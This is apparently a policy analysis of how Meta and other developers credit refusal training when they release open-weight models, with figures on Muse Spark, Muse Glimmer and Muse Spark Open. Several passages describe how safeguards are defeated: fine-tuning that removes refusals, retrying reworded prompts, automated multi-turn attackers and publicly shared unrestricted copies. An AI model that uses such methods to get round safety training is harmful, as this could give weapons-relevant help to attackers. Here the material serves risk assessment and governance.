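The credit given to safeguards is the share of the baseline risk (the risk without them) that they remove, so a credit of 0.9 leaves a tenth of that risk. On a commercial service, the developer controls the safeguards for as long as the service runs, so the credit it measures at launch can last. Once the weights are public, users control the safeguards, and the credit measured at launch may no longer hold.

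### How Meta rates a model

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026) covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. For each area, Meta describes threat scenarios, such as a small cell of people with low or moderate skill becoming able to carry out complex biological or chemical work. Meta then tests the model, typically before adding safety measures, and the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a rating.

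A "moderate or lower" rating means the model could not substantially contribute to any scenario, and Meta may deploy it. A "high" rating means deployment could substantially contribute to one, and Meta may deploy the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A "critical" rating applies when continued development alone could contribute to a scenario. It also applies when the model would enable a scenario that nothing else enables and Meta can't reduce that risk in the planned deployment.

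A high rating therefore doesn't rule out a release. The outcome depends on how much credit Meta gives the safeguards. It usually decides this through another threat-modelling exercise, which draws on test results, incidents involving other models and checks of the safeguards. Either of the two executives can then approve the release or ask for more tests or safeguards. The people who set the baseline also decide how much credit to give, so outsiders depend on Meta's published reports to check the reasoning.

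### What Meta's rules require for open weights

Meta adjusts its tests to the kind of access people will have. For a closed service, its testers consider attackers who can only send prompts, while for open weights they also consider attackers who can continue training the model. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it commits to training the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most that anyone could get out of it.

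Under these rules, refusal training contributes little. If Meta rates a model's baseline biological risk as high and wants to publish its weights, it needs strong evidence that the safeguards withstand realistic attacks, which for open weights include fine-tuning. The safeguards failed in every open-weight model that Hossain and colleagues attacked. On a strict reading, Meta could not currently publish such a model on the basis of its refusal training.

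Meta's numerical example is more lenient. It uses BioTIER, which tests whether models refuse requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. In the example, a model meets the standard if it responds safely to at least 80 percent of ordinary requests and at least 40 percent under a typical set of attacks. Meta says it may raise these figures where the risk is greater. The example has no separate figure for refusals after fine-tuning, so a developer could meet the standard by testing only prompt-based attacks.

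Those percentages also mean less once the model is on someone's own computer. Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of dangerous requests, and a user tries ten differently worded versions of the same question. If each version has an independent chance of success, the probability of getting at least one answer is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

On its own service, Meta might notice the repeated attempts and close the account. Nobody is watching when the user runs a downloaded copy.

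Meta's rules allow its testers to consider the resources that misuse would require, including access to computing, restricted materials and laboratories. A developer could argue on the same grounds that a safeguard deserves credit if removing it takes substantial resources, provided that the developer has measured them.

Moving a model from a closed service to an open release also changes the risk enough that Meta must promptly update its published report. Meta therefore can't simply apply the closed service's rating to the weights.

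### Code World Model and Muse Spark

Meta's earlier practice was looser. In September 2025 it published the weights of Code World Model, a programming model, after concluding that the release added no catastrophic risk beyond what already existed. Its assessment did not cover malicious fine-tuning. The conclusion may have been right, since a weak model can remain weak after further training. But OpenAI had published its fine-tuning study of gpt-oss the month before, so Meta had an example of how to check.

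Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the model a baseline rating of high for chemical and biological risk, because testers could not rule out that a public deployment would materially help someone cause a catastrophe. Meta then added safeguards and lowered the rating to moderate or below. It released Muse Spark in April 2026 as the model behind its Meta AI assistant, but kept the weights private.

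Three safeguards justified the lower rating. Muse Spark refuses dangerous requests, other systems detect and deter people who persist in misusing it, and Meta monitors users' behaviour over long periods. Detection and monitoring run on Meta's servers, so a downloaded copy of the model would not have included them. Muse Spark gave safe responses to 98 percent of the BioTIER requests and 99.4 percent of those about chemical agents, but Meta tested the deployed system and not the model alone, so these results partly reflect the service around the model.

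Other results show how much the remaining safeguards had to block. In a broader test of banned content, an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A company can partly make up for such a weakness by watching for attackers and patching the holes they find. Meta patched holes before launch, after outside testers found a handful of ways to get around the safeguards.

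The moderate rating therefore applies to the model as a service and is little evidence of what would happen if the same weights became public. Keeping Muse Spark closed was consistent with that limit.

### Why Muse Glimmer needed no credit for refusals

In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark. Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, a third-party copy of the release that reproduces Meta's model card, states that Glimmer falls outside the framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway as a precaution and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas.

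Meta compared Glimmer with other open-weight models on chemical and biological risk. The table adds Muse Spark's results from the April report. Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B are about Glimmer's size, and Kimi K3 is much larger. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Muse Spark (closed) | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 49.7 | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
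| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 54.4 | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 55.7 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 87.3 | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | 88.4 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP-Chem) | 85.6 | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |

Glimmer scored below Muse Spark and Kimi K3 on every test, and below Gemma on four of the six. Meta's own tests of the obstacles that usually stop real attackers gave the same rating. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. This argument doesn't depend on Glimmer's refusal training, because anyone who removed the refusals would have a model with less knowledge of these subjects than one they could already download.

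The weak point is that the card describes no attempt to fine-tune Glimmer for harm. Meta inferred the cyber rating from Muse Spark's, reasoning that a weaker model can't be more dangerous. But Muse Spark was a closed service, and the framework adds a round of fine-tuning to the cyber tests for open weights. That requirement didn't apply to Glimmer, which fell outside the framework's definition of Frontier AI. The inference is probably safe here, because Muse Spark was well short of Meta's cyber thresholds and solved none of the scenarios in one demanding test. It would be much less safe for a small model distilled from a model that was just below a threshold.

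### The release of Muse Spark 1.2

When Meta released Glimmer on 10 August, it also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks" (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). It published them on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the two are the same model. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time.

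Meta briefly justifies the release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It says the model received additional safety training because open weights raise their own considerations, and that testing showed strong safeguards in the risk categories Meta measured. It also says the model met the release thresholds of its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The framework's new name suggests that Meta had replaced or revised the one it used in April.

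Meta could have reached that result in several ways. Version 1.2 might have earned a moderate rating even without safeguards, perhaps because Meta had filtered the training data more thoroughly. Its refusals might have survived fine-tuning. Meta might have decided that other open models already offered as much help to an attacker, or the new framework might have set different thresholds. The announcement mentions only the extra safety training and does not say whether anyone tried to undo it by fine-tuning.

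The original Muse Spark had a high baseline, and Meta's later work gave little reason to think the baseline had fallen. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* found that a version built for deeper reasoning kept the original's risk ratings. If version 1.2 also had a high baseline, credit for some safeguard must have brought it down. That credit could not have come from detection or long-term monitoring, because neither runs on downloaded copies.

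For an open release, a full evaluation report is most useful before anyone can download the weights. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said that the full report would be available soon. It had also published the report on the original Muse Spark late, on 28 April, 20 days after the service launched, but it could have changed that service if outside experts had found a serious mistake in the report.

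Meta also made Muse Spark Open easy to modify. It suggests fine-tuning the model with TorchTitan, a free tool, and PyTorch describes support for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This helps legitimate users, and people would have adapted the model without Meta's help. But it makes further training an expected use, so an assessment of only the unmodified weights leaves out much of what people will do with the model.

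Meta still keeps its most advanced model closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, remains proprietary, and that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons for generally not opening such models. In practice, Meta therefore opens a model once it has a stronger one. This limits how far a release can advance publicly available capabilities, however well its refusal training works.

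### How other frameworks treat the question

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also assesses baseline capability before safeguards. OpenAI measures capability with a version of the model that rarely refuses, and fine-tunes it if the weights will be public. For gpt-oss, the altered model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability, so OpenAI did not need to count refusals as a safeguard. This is the clearest precedent for leaving refusals out of the assessment.

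In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits a developer should not cross. A developer may deploy a model that falls between the two with stronger safeguards, so the question of which safeguards count arises here too.

The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer will release the model. This makes it hard to claim full credit for ordinary refusal training in an open release. But the code is voluntary, and Kitson reports that Meta refused to sign it. The AI Act itself still applies, and it exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks.

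In draft guidance on managing misuse risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises developers to decide whether the risk is acceptable before they deploy a model. It warns that they have few ways to undo a release once the weights are widely available. The guidance is also voluntary, and it lets developers judge how much credit to give refusal training.

All of these documents allow for the possibility that users will alter the weights. They differ mainly in how much they leave to the developer. A company can follow any of them and still publish a refusal rate without reporting how the model behaves after someone has tried to remove its refusals, which is the most important result.

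### Arguments for counting refusals

The best reason to give refusal training some credit is that most people use a model without modifying it. Someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse, or a company whose chatbot strays into a dangerous subject, will usually get a refusal, and neither is likely to fine-tune the model or look for a modified copy. If a framework gave refusal training no credit, developers might put less effort into it, and ordinary users would be worse off.

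Frameworks' most serious scenarios also include people with little skill. Meta, for example, is concerned that AI could bring known biological or chemical weapons within reach of people with low or moderate skill. These people are the least able to retrain a model themselves, so refusals may stop some of them for a while.

A model's large size gives its refusals some extra protection. Meta says running Muse Spark Open takes two high-end desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, and fine-tuning it takes considerably more. Many people will therefore use it through a hosting company, which will probably run the original weights and may add filters. An altered copy would reach those users only if a host were willing to run it. But a well-funded group can buy two computers, and the cost of running a model of a given size tends to fall over time.

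A separate argument is that publishing a model like Muse Spark might have given attackers little that they could not already get, if the following test results are a fair guide. In April, Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on its tests of the obstacles facing real attackers. The best open model scored 53.3 percent on chemical threats, against Muse Spark's 66.7, and 56.3 percent on biological threats, against Muse Spark's 50. The two tied at 92 percent on carrying out operations. By August, Kimi K3 was also ahead of Muse Spark on three of the six science tests in the table.

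But this argument undermines the case for counting refusals as a safeguard. If an equally capable open model is available without refusals, someone whose request the new model refuses can switch to it, so the release adds little risk and its refusals prevent little harm. If the new model is clearly better than the alternatives, its refusals may matter, but so does the added risk when someone removes them. A developer therefore can't fully rely on both arguments for the same release.

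Meta's framework doesn't settle how much comparisons with other models should count. It covers an outcome only if people could not already bring it about with existing tools, not counting general-purpose AI. By that standard, the existence of Kimi K3 would not make a dangerous capability acceptable. Yet Meta also tests comparable models and reports the results for context, and the case for Glimmer rests heavily on those results.

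### Arguments against counting them

The main objection to counting refusal training as a safeguard is that only one person has to remove the refusals and share the result, as Morris did with gpt-oss-20b. People with low or moderate skill can then use the modified model if they can find it, without knowing how to fine-tune one.

Giving credit for refusals also affects which safeguards developers build. Filtering the training data, pretraining with removable modules and withholding a component all either cost more money than refusal training or remove more of the model's useful abilities. If a framework gives refusal training the same credit as these measures, it gives developers no reason to choose the more durable ones. A framework that gives refusals no credit in areas of catastrophic risk would reward developers whose measures survive fine-tuning.

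Developers can't undo a release of weights, so giving refusal training too much credit is a harder mistake to correct than giving it too little. That is a reason to require stronger evidence for high credit than for low credit.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the credit for refusals equals the share of would-be misusers who can neither alter the model nor get an altered copy. At *t* months after release,

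credit(*t*) = (1 − *s*) × *u*(*t*)

Here *s* is the share who can remove the refusals themselves, and *u*(*t*) is the share of the others who still have no altered copy. Before anyone publishes such a copy, *u* is 1. Suppose one appears at time *T*, and half of those still without it get it every *h* months. From then on,

*u*(*t*) = ½^((*t* − *T*) ÷ *h*)

Nobody has measured these quantities. As an illustration, the second column of the table gives the credit if 5 percent of misusers can remove the refusals, the altered copy appears after half a month, and *h* is two months.

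Simply counting people probably overstates how effective refusals are, because those who can retrain a model are also more likely to carry out a serious attack. If this 5 percent account for half of the expected harm, as in the third column, the credit starts at 50 percent.

| Time | Credit by number of misusers | Credit by expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release until the altered copy appears | 95% | 50% |
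| 2 months after the copy appears | 47.5% | 25% |
| 4 months after | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| 6 months after | 11.9% | 6.3% |
| 12 months after | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Averaged over the first two years, the credit for refusal training is 13 percent when measured by number of misusers and 7 percent when measured by expected harm. A developer who tested refusals only on release day might have claimed 95 percent.

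The result depends most on when an altered copy appears. If the copy took 12 months to appear instead of half a month, and nothing else changed, the two-year average by number of misusers would rise from 13 to 59 percent. The same formula works for a withheld component if *T* is the date when someone publishes a good substitute. Withholding therefore deserves more credit than suppression only if substitutes take longer to appear than altered copies do. The developer can test this by trying to build a substitute.

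Some misusers would never look for an altered copy. If they make up a fifth of those who can't alter the model themselves, the credit by number never falls below 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 percent. These are the people who give up most easily. They may account for a large share of everyday harms, such as harassing messages, but probably for very little of the risk of a biological attack, which takes persistence. Refusals can therefore deserve substantial credit for reducing everyday harms and almost none for reducing catastrophic ones.

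The calculation also assumes that misusers have no alternative model. If a comparable open model without refusals is already available, the credit for refusal training is close to zero from the first day.

### Rules between full credit and none

The simplest rule would be to rate an open-weight model after fine-tuning it for harm, and to give refusals no credit in catastrophic-risk areas. OpenAI came close to this with gpt-oss. The rule is hard to game and easy for a reviewer to check. But it would treat a model whose refusals disappear after 30 fine-tuning updates the same as one whose refusals last for 30,000, so developers would gain nothing from improving tamper resistance.

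A more flexible rule would give a safeguard credit only if it passed a test of how hard it is to undo. Before testing, the developer decides how much money, skill and computing power an attacker might have. Its testers then try to restore the capability with as few resources as they can, and the safeguard passes only if every attempt exceeds that limit.

The cost threshold should reflect the best-equipped person who might share the unrestricted model, not the typical misuser. Suppose removing a model's refusals costs $20,000. Most people who would misuse the model can't afford that, but a company or wealthy enthusiast who wants an unrestricted version could easily pay it and then publish the result. A framework that set the threshold at $5,000, because its scenario involved a small cell with little money, would count the refusals as a safeguard even though the cell could simply download the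 published version. If the threshold were instead based on the best-equipped person, the refusals and unlearning methods that outsiders have tested so far would earn little or no credit.

A framework could also give refusal training credit for a limited time. The developer could assume that the refusals will last six months and count only the harm they prevent during that time. This makes sense if someone will use the delay. Software companies, for example, could use a model to find and fix flaws before attackers get an unrestricted copy. It makes much less sense for biological weapons, because stockpiling vaccines or improving the screening of DNA orders can take years. And since the developer can't withdraw the model when the six months end, the remaining risk has to be acceptable without the refusals.

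A framework could also allow a release that adds little to what is already public, as Meta did for Glimmer. To prevent small increases from adding up, it could compare each new model with the open models available on a fixed date instead of the latest ones. A developer might find this unfair if a competitor had already published something stronger, since holding back would then protect nobody. As a compromise, the framework could require developers to report both comparisons, and to get senior approval and publish an explanation when a model adds little to the latest open models but too much to the older ones.

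Whichever rule a developer adopts, its decision is much easier to check if it publishes three ratings for each area of risk: one for the model without safeguards, one for the model as released, and one for the released model after the best attempt to remove its safeguards. For an open release in a catastrophic area, the decision should normally rest on the third rating. If Meta's full report on Muse Spark Open gives all three, readers can tell whether the extra safety training changed the risk or only the refusal rate.
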